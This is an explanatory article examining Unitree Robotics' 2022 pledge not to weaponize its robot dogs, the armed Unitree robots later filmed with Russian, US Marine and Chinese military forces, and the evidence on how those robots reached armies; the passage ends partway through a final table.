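# Unitree Robotics, the 2022 pledge not to weaponize robots, and its armed robot dogs

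## The armed robot videos of 2022 and the text of the pledge

Unitree Robotics is a Chinese maker of walking robots. On 6 October 2022, it and five other robotics organisations published an open letter promising not to weaponize their general-purpose robots or support others in doing so. Chinese troops have since appeared on film with Unitree robot dogs that had rifles mounted on them, and US Marines have fired a rocket launcher from a Unitree robot dog. Unitree says it makes civilian robots and does not sell to the Chinese military.

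Wang Xingxing founded Unitree in 2016 in Hangzhou, in eastern China. It is best known for robot dogs, four-legged machines that a person steers or that navigate partly with their own software. The Go series is small and cheap, while the B series is larger and carries heavier loads. The Go2 starts at about $1,600, weighs around 15 kilograms and has 12 joints. According to *ChatGPT's Best Friend*, an article from the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI, it can trot beside its owner, stand on two legs, jump, talk and take photographs. Robots like this are "general-purpose", meaning that the maker sells them for many uses and the buyer chooses among them. An owner can mount a gun on the robot's back in much the same way as a camera or a parcel.

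Anyone who wanted to arm a robot dog on a modest budget was quite likely to end up with one of Unitree's. In August 2022 the Go1, the Go2's predecessor, sold from $2,700, while TechSpot, a technology news site, put Boston Dynamics' robot dog, Spot, at around $75,000. Staff at Boston Dynamics, the American company that led the open letter, also discuss a customer's plans before they sell one. Buyers could order a Go1 without such a discussion from Unitree's website or Chinese online marketplaces, and White (2022), in *Russia's Killer Robot 'Dog' Is Made in China, Available for $2,700 Online*, found several more on eBay for closer to $5,000. By 2023 Unitree held over 60 percent of the world market for four-legged robots by units sold, according to ThreatBeat, a small security site.

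### Guns on commercial robots

A defence supplier armed a robot dog before the hobbyists did. In October 2021 Ghost Robotics, an American firm that sells robot dogs to the US military, showed one with a rifle in a pod on its back at a US Army conference, as Popular Science reported in *Ghost Robotics now makes a lethal robot dog*. The gun came from another company, Sword International, and Military Times (2022) gave its effective range as 1,200 metres. By the summer of 2022 the Chinese armed forces had also tried out four-legged robot designs that could carry a standard infantry rifle.

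The signatories said that homemade armed robots had alarmed them. In March 2022 Alexander Atamanov, a Russian-born inventor who had founded the hoverbike company Hoversurf, posted a video of a robot dog firing a submachine gun at targets on a snowy range. Few people noticed until July, when the clip spread on Twitter. Vice's *Robot Dog Not So Cute With Submachine Gun Strapped to Its Back* matched the feet, ports and joint covers to a Unitree model on sale for about $3,000. The recoil pushed the barrel upward, and the robot took a moment to regain its balance. Someone off camera was most likely firing the gun by remote control. The robot had a Russian flag and a wolf's-head patch of a kind that people associate with Russian special forces, though anyone can buy one. The War Zone's *This Submachine Gun-Equipped Robot Dog Goes Full John Wick At Shooting Range* could not establish where Atamanov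 had filmed the video. It is good evidence that a private person could arm a Unitree robot, but only weak evidence of any military use.

Other amateurs had similar trouble. Video bloggers who built a remotely fired mount for the Go1 found that the robot could topple from the recoil, or just from the weight of a firearm, and that it performed worst with an assault rifle.

On 15 August 2022, at Army-2022, the Russian Defence Ministry's arms fair outside Moscow, a company called Machine Intellect presented the "M-81", a robot dog with an RPG-26 anti-tank rocket launcher on its back and a black cloth suit over its body. The developers told the state news agency RIA Novosti that it could shoot, carry weapons, patrol and deliver medicine. Reporters recognised it within hours. The Insider's *Chinese home bot passed off as combat robodog* identified it as a Go1 by its octagonal head and front cameras,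 both visible through the cloth. The Insider also found that Machine Intellect had been registered that April at an ordinary apartment building in St Petersburg. According to The Moscow Times' *Russian RPG-Armed Robot Dog Revealed to Be Chinese Home Bot* (2022), the developers did not comment on the likeness and attributed the dog shape to "bionics", the imitation of animal structures. A Russian technology outlet reported that the M-81 cost a million rubles, then about $16,500, or six times the price of a Go1.

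The robot's value as a weapon was doubtful. The footage shows it walking, lying down and turning, but never firing. Unitree rated the Go1 to carry roughly three kilograms, and The Insider put the weight of a loaded RPG-26 at 4.7 kilograms, though other outlets gave lower figures that would put the launcher just about within the robot's limit. The War Zone, in *Russia's Rocket-Toting Robot Dog Is Chinese, For Sale On Alibaba* (2022), doubted that the robot could aim the launcher or withstand the shock of a shot. But payload was already less of an obstacle than the Go1 suggested, because in July 2022 Unitree had shown the B1, which it said could carry up to 80 kilograms.

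### Unitree's answer in August 2022

Unitree had already responded to the Atamanov clip in late July, tweeting that it "opposes any form of refit and behavior that is harmful" to people and that it made and sold only civilian products. The day after the Moscow display, its co-founder Chen Li told the South China Morning Post that the company did not know of any such use, that all its products were for civilians and that it did not support military applications of any kind (*Chinese robotic dog maker Unitree distances itself from Russian report*, 2022). Unitree also said it could not trace where the robot had come from, and blamed resellers.

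The reseller explanation is plausible. The Insider found that the Go1 was sold by Robosobaka, a Russian shop whose parent company was a major supplier of ordinary computers to two Russian ministries. Nothing shows that the M-81 came through that shop, but such a route would put at least one company between Unitree and the person who armed the robot.

Critics replied that Unitree had made little effort to prevent military use of its robots. The Register's *Russian military uses Chinese drones and bots in combat, over manufacturers' protests* (2022) questioned whether Unitree checked its customers, and set its statement beside one from DJI, the Chinese drone maker, which had vowed that April to cut off any distributor or reseller that sold its products for military purposes. Unitree made no such threat in its reported answers. The Independent's *Russian robot dog armed with rockets appears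 to be modified Chinese pet* (2022) found no safeguard against arming the robots except a clause that excluded damage from "unauthorised modification" from the warranty. Boston Dynamics' terms, by contrast, forbid buyers to use a robot as a weapon or modify it to hold one, and a buyer who does so loses the warranty, updates and repairs.

A later discovery complicates the claim about tracing. In 2025 two security researchers, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, found that Unitree had shipped the Go1 with a remote-access service without telling owners. Axios reported in *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) that anyone who came across the service's public web interface could see where the robots were. At least some Go1s could therefore be located, but the service would not have revealed who had bought a robot or through which reseller, and no one has shown that Unitree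 used it to find robots. Makris could not tell whether the company had intended a backdoor or had just programmed carelessly. Unitree said that hackers had illegally obtained a management key, and it shut the service down.

### The letter, clause by clause

Seven weeks after the Moscow fair, Unitree signed the letter with Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Boston Dynamics, Clearpath Robotics and Open Robotics. Crowe (2022), in *Open letter pledges not to weaponize robots*, noted that some of the signatories' robots had appeared in the armed videos. The full text, which ANYbotics still hosts as *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*, is about a page long. It opens with the benefits of mobile robots and the danger from "untrustworthy people", and the commitments take up one paragraph near the end.

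The six signatories' central promise is that they "will not weaponize our advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software they develop for advanced robotics. Unitree would break this promise if, for example, it sold a robot with a gun mount or wrote software to aim and fire a weapon. Anyone could spot the breach if the company showed such a product in a catalogue or at a trade fair, but private engineering work for one customer would be known only to the people involved, unless someone disclosed it. Film of an armed Unitree robot does not by itself prove a breach, because it seldom shows who attached the weapon. Atamanov's video would not have put Unitree in breach of this clause even if the letter had existed in March 2022. The clause also does not cover robots that a signatory might build specifically for an army, since those are not general-purpose.

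The signatories add that they "will not support others to do so", but they do not define "support". Open Robotics, which maintains the widely used free robot software ROS, interpreted the word narrowly. Its 2022 announcement of the letter said that its open licences made it "difficult, if not impossible" to keep the software out of weapons, but that it would give no expertise or labour to people building them. A post on the ROS community's forum, *We need to talk about ROSM, RTK, WMI, GVSC, Weaponization*, interpreted it much more broadly. Its writer, who owned a Go1 and had received complaints for putting a toy gel gun on it, noted that a US Army project had fitted its robotics kit to four Spots and that the Army's software was built on ROS. On that basis, the writer declared Clearpath already in violation and Open Robotics "in good company". The post documents links between the signatories'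 products and Army vehicle programmes, but it does not show that any signatory helped to mount a weapon. If every sale of a dual-use part counted as support, hardly any robot maker could keep the promise.

The cases that matter for Unitree lie between those two. If Unitree sells robots to a buyer it knows will arm them, that looks like support on any sensible reading. Supplying spare parts or repairs to a unit it has already seen on film with armed robots probably does too. A sale through a reseller to an end user Unitree never hears about looks more like negligence. Telling these cases apart requires order books, service records and messages, which Unitree and its distributors hold. Outsiders can see some of this evidence only when a buyer has to publish its purchases, as public bodies sometimes do.

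The signatories also promise that, "when possible", they will "carefully review our customers' intended applications". Military Times cited the words "when possible" as the reason for scepticism, and they matter a lot in Unitree's case. Boston Dynamics sells $75,000 machines through its own staff, who can nearly always ask what the buyer wants them for, while Unitree sells $2,700 machines through online marketplaces and can truthfully say it rarely gets the chance. The promise therefore binds Boston Dynamics fairly tightly and Unitree hardly at all, unless "possible" also covers what Unitree could have arranged, such as a contract requiring resellers to screen their buyers. Unitree would clearly breach the promise if it took a large direct order without asking about the intended use, or shipped the robots after learning that the buyer planned to arm them. The customer and the sales staff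 would know about the breach, and a journalist posing as a buyer might discover it. The sales evidence of 2025 raises more sharply the question of whether such reviews can work at all.

The undertaking to "explore the development of technological features that could mitigate or reduce these risks" is even weaker. A company would break it only by doing nothing at all, and since nobody has to publish results, only the company's own engineers could tell. Slayton (2022), in *Companies behind robot dogs asks countries not to arm the robot dogs*, observed that it was unclear what such features would be, or what they would do about armed robots already in use. Vice's *Hacker Finds Kill Switch for Submachine Gun–Wielding Robot Dog* had already described a crude example, a radio-operated cut-off that shipped with Unitree's dogs and made them collapse on the spot. Anyone with the right transmitter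 could use it to disable a dog, but it did not prevent an owner from arming one.

The most disputed sentence in the pledge appears to be an exception. The signatories say that they are "not taking issue with existing technologies that nations and their government agencies use" for defence and law enforcement. The sentence contains no promise that anyone could breach, but it matters because it may exempt armies from the promises before it.

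Ventresca (2022), in *6 robot makers just promised not to weaponize their tech*, read it to mean that the companies did not necessarily oppose weaponized robots, only armed robots in the hands of private citizens and companies. The rest of the letter gives this reading some support, since it describes harm from untrustworthy individuals and from "a small number of people" with makeshift weapons, and never mentions soldiers as a danger. If Ventresca is right, the signatories never objected to an army bolting a rifle to a Unitree robot, and Unitree could even help. The sentence names no particular nations, so this would hold for the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, as much as for the US Army.

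On the narrower reading, the signatories merely decline to criticise weapons that states already have, such as armed drones. This fits the wording better, because "existing technologies" is an odd phrase for guns that no one has yet mounted on a robot dog, and declining to take issue with other people's weapons is different from reserving a right to help make new ones. The promise not to weaponize also has no exception for government customers. Boston Dynamics' conduct partly supports this reading. The company offers Spot to police and armed forces for jobs like bomb inspection, under terms of sale that ban weapons for everyone. Yet when Vice criticised the sentence as a hedge in *Robot Dog Maker Boston Dynamics Pledges Not to Let Its Robots Kill*, a company spokesperson answered that Boston Dynamics had made "a broader commitment not to weaponize any of our robots, period". This presumably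 meant broader than the letter, which suggests that the lead signatory itself considered the letter looser than its own commitment. The narrower reading is still the more natural one, but the drafters could have removed the ambiguity with half a sentence. Unitree told the South China Morning Post that it supports no military applications, which was stricter than the letter on either reading.

Finally, the signatories call on policymakers to prohibit the robots' "misuse", and on everyone else in robotics to make similar pledges. A company could go against this only by lobbying to block such a law, which public records might reveal. The pledge they ask others to make is wider than their own: not to "build, authorize, support, or enable" the attachment of weapons. A promise not to "enable" this would be hard to keep for a company that sells through open marketplaces, and the six signatories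 don't use the word in their own promise about other people's weapons.

Boston Dynamics followed up on the call for legislation. It says it helped to develop a bill in its home state of Massachusetts, and in July 2025 one of its lawyers testified in favour of the bill. *Experts support Massachusetts bill to ban weaponized robots* (Wessling, 2025) described a ban on modifying, selling or operating a robot with a weapon on it, with exemptions for the US Department of Defense and for defence companies working under its contracts. The state's House of Representatives passed a version by 155 votes to 1 on 20 May 2026, according to Speaker Ron Mariano's *House Passes Judiciary, Public Health and Transportation Bills* (2026). Two months later, the law firm Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026) still described the bill as pending, with the formal session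 due to end on 31 July. The military exemption shows that Boston Dynamics, the most active signatory, was targeting private individuals who arm robots and post videos of them. It does not prove the permissive reading of the letter, because a company can promise more than it asks the law to impose on everybody.

The letter names no monitor, does not require anyone to report sales or incidents, and sets no penalty or end date. It does not specify who would decide whether a signatory had broken the pledge, or how the others could expel it. Engadget called the letter non-binding in *Boston Dynamics and other industry heavyweights pledge not to build war robots*.

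### How others received it

Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons, welcomed the letter as "an important further development". In *Robotics industry takes a stand*, the campaign's Catherine Connolly added that the promise covered only one class of robot and left the signatories free to work with armies and police on others. She pointed to Hyundai, which owns Boston Dynamics. Hyundai Rotem, a sister company of Boston Dynamics, was developing a legged "defense robot" that would combine unmanned weapons with autonomous technology, and Hyundai had described another of Rotem's military robots as based on Spot. Connolly called for binding international law and saw company pledges as a step toward it.

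Gizmodo's *Boston Dynamics Promises Not to Make a Robocop* was harsher, arguing that the pledge meant little once the robots had left the factory and that refusing to work with police and armies would have achieved more. Such a refusal would have cost the signatories real business, which was largely Gizmodo's point. The Robot Report, a robotics industry news site, was kinder and gave the group one of its innovation awards for the pledge.

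Another objection was that the letter bound the companies least likely to arm a robot and left out the one already supplying an army. Ghost Robotics, whose robot had carried the rifle in 2021, did not sign. Its chief executive, Jiren Parikh, had told TechCrunch, in remarks repeated by The Daily Dot, that the company did not make the weapons and was "not going to dictate to our government customers how they use the robots". He did limit those customers to the United States and allied governments. Unitree did not fit neatly into either group. It had signed and said it wanted no military business, but an army could order its robots online, as Atamanov apparently had.

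## Armed Unitree robots in American and Chinese exercises, 2023 and 2024

On 9 September 2023, eleven months after Unitree signed the pledge, US Marines fired an anti-tank rocket from one of its robots at Twentynine Palms, a Marine Corps base in the California desert. A Marine training unit ran the test with scientists from the Office of Naval Research. *Marines test emerging technologies at The Combat Center* (Bray, 2023) identifies the weapon as an M72, a light rocket launcher that infantry carry. In Air Force Times' *Watch Marines fire rocket from creepy robot goat available on Amazon* (2023), an officer involved said the purpose was to let the Marine stay behind cover while the weapon went forward.

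The Marines published the images themselves, starting with a video on 27 September (Webb, 2023, *U.S. Marines test fire the M72 LAW with a Robotic Goat*) and adding photographs in October. Their captions call the machine a "robotic goat" and don't name its maker. Vice's *US Marines Strapped a Rocket Launcher to a Robot Dog* identified it as a Unitree Go1, which anyone could buy on Amazon for about $5,000. The War Zone's *Marines Test Fire Robot Dog Armed With Rocket Launcher* was slightly more cautious, calling it similar, "if not identical", to the Chinese robot that had appeared with weapons in Russia. The identification depends on the robot's appearance, but it is fairly safe because the Marines' pictures are clear and easy to compare with the Go1.

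Some later accounts, including one from Kharon, an American firm that researches sanctions and security risks, put the test in November 2023. The Marines' own video and photographs are dated September. According to Wikipedia, Forbes published photographs of the armed Go1 in November, which probably led to the mistake.

A Marine from the Office of Naval Research says in the video that the Go1 is a test platform and "not what we would issue to Marines", so the test is poor evidence that the US military planned to field armed Unitree robots. It matters more for interpreting the Chinese footage that followed. The Marines mounted a rocket launcher on a Unitree robot, and nothing suggests that the company knew about the test or helped with it. The PLA could also have armed Unitree's robots without the company's help.

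### The six-nation exercise of November 2023

Two months after the Marines' test, rifle-carrying robot dogs appeared at an exercise in China with troops from Cambodia, Laos, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam. *China's military shows off rifle-toting robot dogs* (Lendon and Gan, 2024), a CNN article, describes a video of them from the state broadcaster CCTV. The exercise was probably Aman Youyi-2023, which Chinese officials included in a review of the year's military activity (quoted in Erickson, 2024).

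Lendon and Gan did not name the robots' maker or mention any shots. Without a visible logo or a model name, the November 2023 sighting should not count against Unitree. The company is an obvious guess because of its share of the world market, but most of that market was presumably civilian, and the PLA had other suppliers. China has dozens of robot companies, a few of which focus on robot dogs, according to Newsio's *China's robotic dogs still a novelty to most as firms grapple* (2024). In October 2025 Chinese media showed the PLA using another company's "Robot Wolf" in mock beach landings.

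### Golden Dragon, May 2024

The evidence from the following spring is much better. China and Cambodia have held an annual exercise called Golden Dragon since 2016. In 2024 it ran in Cambodia from 16 to 30 May, officially as practice for counter-terrorism and humanitarian relief. According to MyInd's *China unveils rifle-firing robot dog in joint military exercise with Cambodia* (2024), 760 Chinese and 1,315 Cambodian troops took part.

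An armed robot dog appeared there in two settings. On 16 May, at a military police base in Kampong Chhnang province, Chinese troops showed one to the commander-in-chief of Cambodia's armed forces and a senior officer of the PLA's Southern Theater Command. The news agency AFP photographed the event, and the caption describes a "machine gun equipped" robot at a demonstration but does not mention a shot. On 25 May, CCTV released a film about two minutes long in which a robot dog fires a rifle. CNN and the defence publisher Janes illustrated their stories about the film with AFP's photograph, which makes the two occasions easy to confuse.

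The film shows a training session early in the exercise. According to Global Times' *PLA's robot dogs demonstrate capabilities at China-Cambodia joint drills* (2024), soldiers playing armed terrorists hid in a building, and the robot, armed with a QBZ-95, a Chinese assault rifle, went in ahead of the infantry. CCTV did not report how accurately the robot shot or whether the rounds were live.

CCTV showed two different robots, and much of the later confusion comes from reports that treated them as one. The table combines descriptions from Global Times and CCTV+'s *Robot dog highlighted at China-Cambodia joint military exercise* (2024), the broadcaster's English text for other news outlets, and adds each robot's most likely model.

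| | Smaller robot | Larger robot |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 15 kg | About 50 kg |
| Task | Scouting streets and sending back pictures | Leading an assault on a building |
| Weapon | None mentioned | QBZ-95 rifle |
| Control during the exercise | Soldier with a remote control | Operator |
| What CCTV said it could do by itself | Plan routes, avoid obstacles, approach targets | Nothing |
| Most likely model | Go2 | B1 |

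Unitree almost certainly made the armed robot. The Financial Times, in an article reprinted by the NZ Herald, reported that the film shows Unitree's name on the robot that leads the infantry and fires. The Guardian also reported seeing the name on the robot's side. When the Financial Times asked Unitree about the film, the company denied any part in the robot's military use, but its published answer did not dispute that it had made the robot. In May 2025 the House Select Committee on China's *Letter to Secretary Hegseth, Secretary Lutnick, and Chairman Carr* repeated that the rifle-carrying robot was Unitree's, though this adds little evidence if the committee relied on press reports.

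The armed robot's model is less certain. The Guardian's article, which also ran on AOL as *Meet the Chinese army's latest weapon*, called it a Go2. Kharon, describing the same film, called it a B1. In August 2026 Michael Martina of Reuters wrote that Chinese state television had shown Go2s alongside Chinese troops and a modified B1 firing an assault rifle. Martina did not date the footage, but the combination of models fits the Golden Dragon exercise well.

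The armed robot was almost certainly a Unitree, and its weight makes it very likely a B1. A Go2 weighs around 15 kilograms, the figure a Chinese soldier gave CCTV for the scout, and adding a rifle of a few kilograms would leave it well short of 50 kilograms. The B1 is much bigger, and a rifle would be a light load for it. The logo doesn't show which model it was, because the newspapers reported seeing the company's name and not a model name. The Guardian probably matched a Unitree logo to Unitree's best-known product. The scout was probably a Go2, but the evidence is thinner: its weight, Martina's description, and a line in ThePrint (2024) attributing both robots to Unitree without giving a reason.

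Some reports also credited the armed robot with autonomy that CCTV had claimed only for the 15-kilogram scout. CCTV said the scout could plan routes and avoid obstacles, but its text described the armed robot only as "advancing swiftly under the control of an operator". The Guardian described a soldier steering the armed robot with a handheld device. In June, Shane (2024) wrote in *Chinese military's rifle-toting robot dogs raise concerns in Congress* that the 110-pound robot with the rifle could do many tasks autonomously. Fox News, citing that coverage, then reported that the robots could "carry and fire automatic rifles autonomously". CCTV had not specified who fired the rifle, but presumably the operator did. Even the scout's autonomy is only a claim, since Global Times reported that soldiers steered it by remote control through the mock streets.

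It's harder to judge how close the PLA was to deploying such robots. An unnamed expert told the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times that armies do not usually bring new equipment to a joint exercise, so the robots must have reached "a certain level of technical maturity". This is weak evidence, because an army may also bring a new machine abroad to impress its hosts and the media, and the 16 May demonstration looks like a case of that. The same expert said that the PLA was still testing several types of robot dog, and a soldier in CCTV's film described what the armed robot did "during our training". The film shows that Chinese troops trained with an armed Unitree robot, but not that any unit had adopted one as regular equipment.

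### Unitree's denial

Unitree told the Financial Times at the end of May that it made its products for civilian use, did not sell them to China's military and had no part in deploying them for military purposes. It also denied having "any contractual or business relationship with any military-related parties". This was a factual claim that sales records could contradict, so it went further than the company's 2022 answer about the Russian robot. Its scope depends partly on whether "military-related" covers a civilian university that does weapons research, which became important when Unitree's customer records came under scrutiny in 2025.

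Even if the denial is true, the PLA could have bought the robots through a reseller or from another organisation that had ordered them from Unitree. The Financial Times could not establish how the army got them. HongShan, a Chinese venture capital firm that had backed Unitree since 2020, told the newspaper that if anyone obtained the robots from third parties, this was beyond Unitree's control. Unitree had offered much the same defence in 2022.

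That defence is weaker for a B1. Hobbyists could order a Go1 online, but the B series is industrial equipment. Martina gave a US list price of just under $100,000 for a B-series robot, and at such prices the maker or its distributor would normally talk to the customer and often service the machine later. Unitree probably also sold far fewer B1s than Go1s, so it would have had fewer orders to search. This doesn't show that Unitree knew where the armed robot came from. But Unitree had pledged to review customers' plans "when possible", and it probably could have done so for a B1, at least for the first buyer.

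Unitree could also have asked its distributors afterwards who had ordered B1s, or threatened to cut off anyone who supplied the army, as DJI had done in 2022. The Financial Times reported neither step. By August 2024 Unitree was showing visiting journalists its latest models, including a small companion dog and an industrial one strong enough to lift a person. Neither the Financial Times nor Newsio mentioned any change to how the company sold its robots. Unitree did not reply when Kharon asked it in July 2025 about the exercises and any agreements with the PLA.

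Unitree's investors owned part of the company, so they might have pressed it harder than the other signatories could. Unitree had raised one billion yuan in February 2024 in a round that left the food delivery company Meituan with an 8 percent stake. HongShan, another investor, said it did not invest in businesses that operate to support military use, a standard that covers a company's purpose but not what happens to its products. Meituan and two other backers did not respond to the Financial Times.

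### The request in Congress

The film got a quicker response in Washington. On 5 June 2024 the office of Vern Buchanan, a Republican congressman from Florida, drafted an amendment to the annual defence bill. *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 118–36* (Buchanan, 2024) is one sentence long and would require the Secretary of Defense to report to Congress on China's use of "rifle-toting robot dogs" and the threat this posed to national security. It set no deadline and did not mention Unitree. The House adopted the amendment without objection, but passed the full bill by only 217 votes to 199.

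Buchanan told Fox News that the United States had experimented with similar robots, but China's decision to put weapons on them and show them off at military exercises was worrying. The Marines had fired a rocket launcher from a Chinese robot dog nine months earlier and posted the video. The amendment covered only China's use of the robots, so a report could have met its terms without addressing how easily anyone, including the Marines, could arm the same machines.

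Buchanan saw no reason to think the Senate would remove the request. The request became section 1069J of the House's *Servicemember Quality of Life Improvement and National Defense Authorization Act*, but the House bill did not become law in that form. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2025 NDAA*, leaders of the two armed services committees released a negotiated text on 7 December 2024. The president approved it on 23 December. It is unclear whether that text included the request for a robot dog report.

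The final law does order a related study, but of the Pentagon's own use of ground robots from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Section 1078, which AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1078* (2024) reproduces from a database of AI legislation, gave the Pentagon 180 days to list the robots it used, assess their security risks and recommend whether to ban them. The definition covers remotely operated and autonomous machines that move on the ground, which would include a Go1. Any ban would begin a year after the Pentagon delivered its report, and only if the report recommended it. Even then, the Secretary of Defense or the head of a military department could allow a purchase in the national interest.

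## The 2025 footage, Unitree's customers and its defence

In April 2025 the Chinese military released a propaganda video titled "The Robot Dog's Time to Kill Has Come". Soldiers run alongside a robot dog with an automatic rifle on its back, and the robot fires and hits a target. A close-up then shows the logo of Unitree's Go2, whereas viewers of the 2024 film from Cambodia had to work out the model from the robot's weight. In an investigation that July, Kharon considered the video the most explicit sign yet of Unitree's entanglement with the PLA.

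YingYu Lin, who studies the PLA at Tamkang University in Taiwan, told Kharon that the video reflected "a moment of mutual understanding between both sides" and could lead to purchases. This is a guess about motives, since the PLA could have filmed the logo without asking the manufacturer, and Kharon could not establish how the PLA got its robots.

On 2 July 2025 the Chongqing Vocational College of Intelligent Engineering, set up by the local government and the technology company Huawei, posted pictures of a military training exercise with two armed Unitree dogs. One carried a rifle. The other launched a rocket across an athletic field and set a target on fire, to cheers. State media said that students, teachers and a military training team had developed the demonstration. The reports did not name Unitree as a participant, so the exercise is fairly good evidence that people in China can arm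 these robots without the company's help, as the Marines had done in California. Unitree also now had a specific institution it could contact.

### The university customers

Kharon searched Chinese procurement data from 2018 to May 2025 for Unitree's buyers. WallStreetCN, a Chinese news outlet, had already counted nearly 30 universities and colleges that had bought Unitree products over five years. Kharon found that at least eight of the university customers held government or military licences for classified defence research and manufacturing, and that at least five were on US or Canadian export control lists. Two, Harbin Institute of Technology and Nanjing University of Aeronautics, belong to the "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group of universities that train staff and do research for the arms industry. In 2020 the United States put Harbin on its Entity List, which restricts American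 exports to listed organisations, for seeking American technology for Chinese missile programmes.

The most damaging record concerns North University of China, which does weapons research for the PLA. In documents from December 2022, two months after Unitree signed the pledge, the university gave the purpose of its Unitree purchase as "weapon science and technology". The phrase is probably the name of an academic discipline rather than a plan to arm the robots. The House Select Committee on China cites a notice of 12 December 2022 with the results of a tender for "Ordnance Science and Technology", under a programme for building up university disciplines, and the two phrases look like translations of the same Chinese words. If so, a weapons department bought the robots with money for weapons research and teaching. It is not known how the university used them.

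Kharon found no contract between Unitree and the PLA. Purchase records usually end with the first buyer, so they would not show whether a university later armed a robot or lent it to the army, and secret purchases would not appear. Defence links are also common among Chinese universities. Charles Sun, a China policy analyst, wrote in War on the Rocks that more than 150 of them had credentials for classified weapons research by 2017. A company selling robots to engineering schools could easily end up with eight such customers without seeking military business. Kharon's business is also selling intelligence about such risks, which gives it a reason to present connections as alarming.

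Still, these universities have closer ties to the military than ordinary schools do. China's policy of military-civil fusion puts civilian companies, universities and technology to military use, and some universities supply the army directly. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, found the Seven Sons among the top winners in a dataset of the PLA's AI-related contracts. In August 2026 the PLA's official newspaper urged researchers to move robot technology faster from laboratories to military training grounds, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *From Dance Floor to War* (2026).

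Sun argues that the policy does not depend on Unitree's cooperation, because tax breaks, state-supported industrial zones, university buyers and standards committees draw a successful company into military work without any order to take part. In November 2025 Wang Xingxing became vice-chair of a national committee on standards for humanoid robots, alongside a research institute of a state defence conglomerate and several of the Seven Sons. Sun and Nye argue in *Policy Support for Robotics Firms Shows Defense Integration* that such committees pass companies' innovations on to the defence sector.

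Some of this evidence, such as the reduced tax rate for certified high-tech companies, would fit almost any successful Chinese technology firm. Sun also found no mention of the military in Unitree's 364-page share prospectus and treated that as evidence, though a company with no military business would leave the subject out too. But Sun is probably right that Unitree's robots would still end up in military research even if the company refused every order from the PLA.

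### The House letter and the PLA's tender

The House committee had written to the Pentagon, the Commerce Department and the Federal Communications Commission on 6 May 2025, two months before Kharon published. Members of both parties asked them to investigate Unitree and consider restricting it. The letter partly corroborates Kharon's findings, because the committee cited procurement notices of its own. Besides the North University tender, it cited a purchase of four-legged robots by special police in Tianjin in June 2021 and a sale to Beihang University that August, though the title of the Beihang notice refers to a force-feedback glove. Both came before the pledge, which does not forbid sales to police.

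The committee's most serious charge was that Unitree had signed a formal partnership in 2025 with Chongqing Jianshe, an arms maker that helped develop the PLA's "Machine Wolf", an armed four-legged robot. However, the committee's sources for this were a post on the Chinese messaging service WeChat and an online article whose title called the cooperation "speculation".

A year later Kharon looked for links between Unitree and the wolf robots and reported only an indirect one. In March 2026 Unitree released a firefighting robot dog with Baweitong, a transport data company in Hangzhou. Baweitong had signed a cooperation agreement the month before with Wuba Intelligent Technology, which makes the wolf robots. Kharon is unlikely to have left out a signed partnership with Jianshe if it could confirm one, so the committee's claim is doubtful.

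For *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*, published in October 2025, Reuters reviewed hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records. It found a PLA tender from November 2024 for robot dogs that could use AI to scout in groups and remove explosives. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had filled the order and did not report a bid from Unitree. Because the PLA was willing to advertise for some of these robots in public, the lack of any known contract with Unitree counts in the company's favour, but only slightly, since the army can also buy in secret.

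### Unitree's defence

Unitree gave its main public answer on 2 September 2025, in a post on X about its plan to sell shares on a Chinese stock exchange. The English text, which Beijing News reproduced that day in *宇树科技:10月至12月向证券交易所提交上市申请文件* (2025), begins "Unitree Robotics has always been a civilian robotics company". Sun dates the statement to August, but Caixin's *Chinese Robot Startup Unitree Gears Up for Market Debut* (2025) also gives 2 September. According to Sun, Unitree added that third parties had made all the military modifications to its robots. The Exchange Asia's *China's Unitree Robotics Plans IPO Filing This Year* also reported that the company was distancing itself from the footage of Chinese drills.

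Unitree also said that around 80 percent of its robot dogs went to research, education and consumers, and the rest to industrial work such as inspection and firefighting, according to *China's Unitree Robotics to Apply for IPO in Fourth Quarter* (Zhang and Zhou, 2025). This breakdown has no military category, but a university weapons department would presumably count as research and education.

Martina found that Wang's 2016 master's thesis listed defence among the possible future uses of its findings, alongside security, family and education. This is only a small objection to the word "always", because a student's list of applications proves very little about the company.

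Nothing public contradicts Unitree's claim that third parties armed the robots, and the Chongqing exercise supports it. But the claim addresses only the accusation that Unitree armed them itself. Unitree had also promised not to support others in arming its robots and to review its customers' plans "when possible", and it could still have broken either promise if a third party made the modifications.

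Unitree also has a disclaimer for its robot dogs, which prohibits unauthorised modification and makes users responsible for the consequences of their actions. Users promise not to support terrorism, weapons of mass destruction or "any other military purposes that jeopardize national security and interests". But a Chinese soldier could fairly say that arming a robot for the PLA serves national security, and nothing in the disclaimer specifically forbids mounting a gun. A plain ban on weapons, like the one in Boston Dynamics' terms, would have avoided this problem.

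In another clause of the disclaimer, users promise that they are not subject to sanctions or trade restrictions by any country. Unitree warns that those who are may be unable to register or use its services. This may be stricter than Unitree intended, since Harbin Institute of Technology is on the US Entity List and would seem to fail the condition. However, the disclaimer appears in English on Unitree's online shop, and Chinese universities may buy under other terms.

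Unitree did not respond to Kharon or Reuters in 2025. Austin Wang, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, gave Kharon a possible reason. In March 2025 China introduced new restrictions on what people can publish about the military. Even if Unitree knows more about how the PLA uses its robots, Wang said, "they cannot disclose them without breaking the law". It is therefore hard to blame Unitree for its silence, but its denials are also less reassuring, because the company could not safely correct them if it learned something new. The restrictions would not obviously stop Unitree from banning weapons in its contracts or requiring dealers to check their customers.

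### Three routes to the army

Unitree could have knowingly sold the PLA its robots, or the PLA could have obtained them through a university or dealer, or bought them like any other customer. The footage is compatible with all three possibilities.

| Route | What Unitree would know | Evidence that would point to it | Public evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing sale to the PLA | The buyer and probably the purpose | A contract, a delivery record or repair visits to a military unit | None |
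| Transfer through a university or dealer | The first buyer, and the end user only if it asked | A filmed robot's serial number on a university's or dealer's order, with a loan or resale record | Sales to defence-linked universities, but no known transfer |
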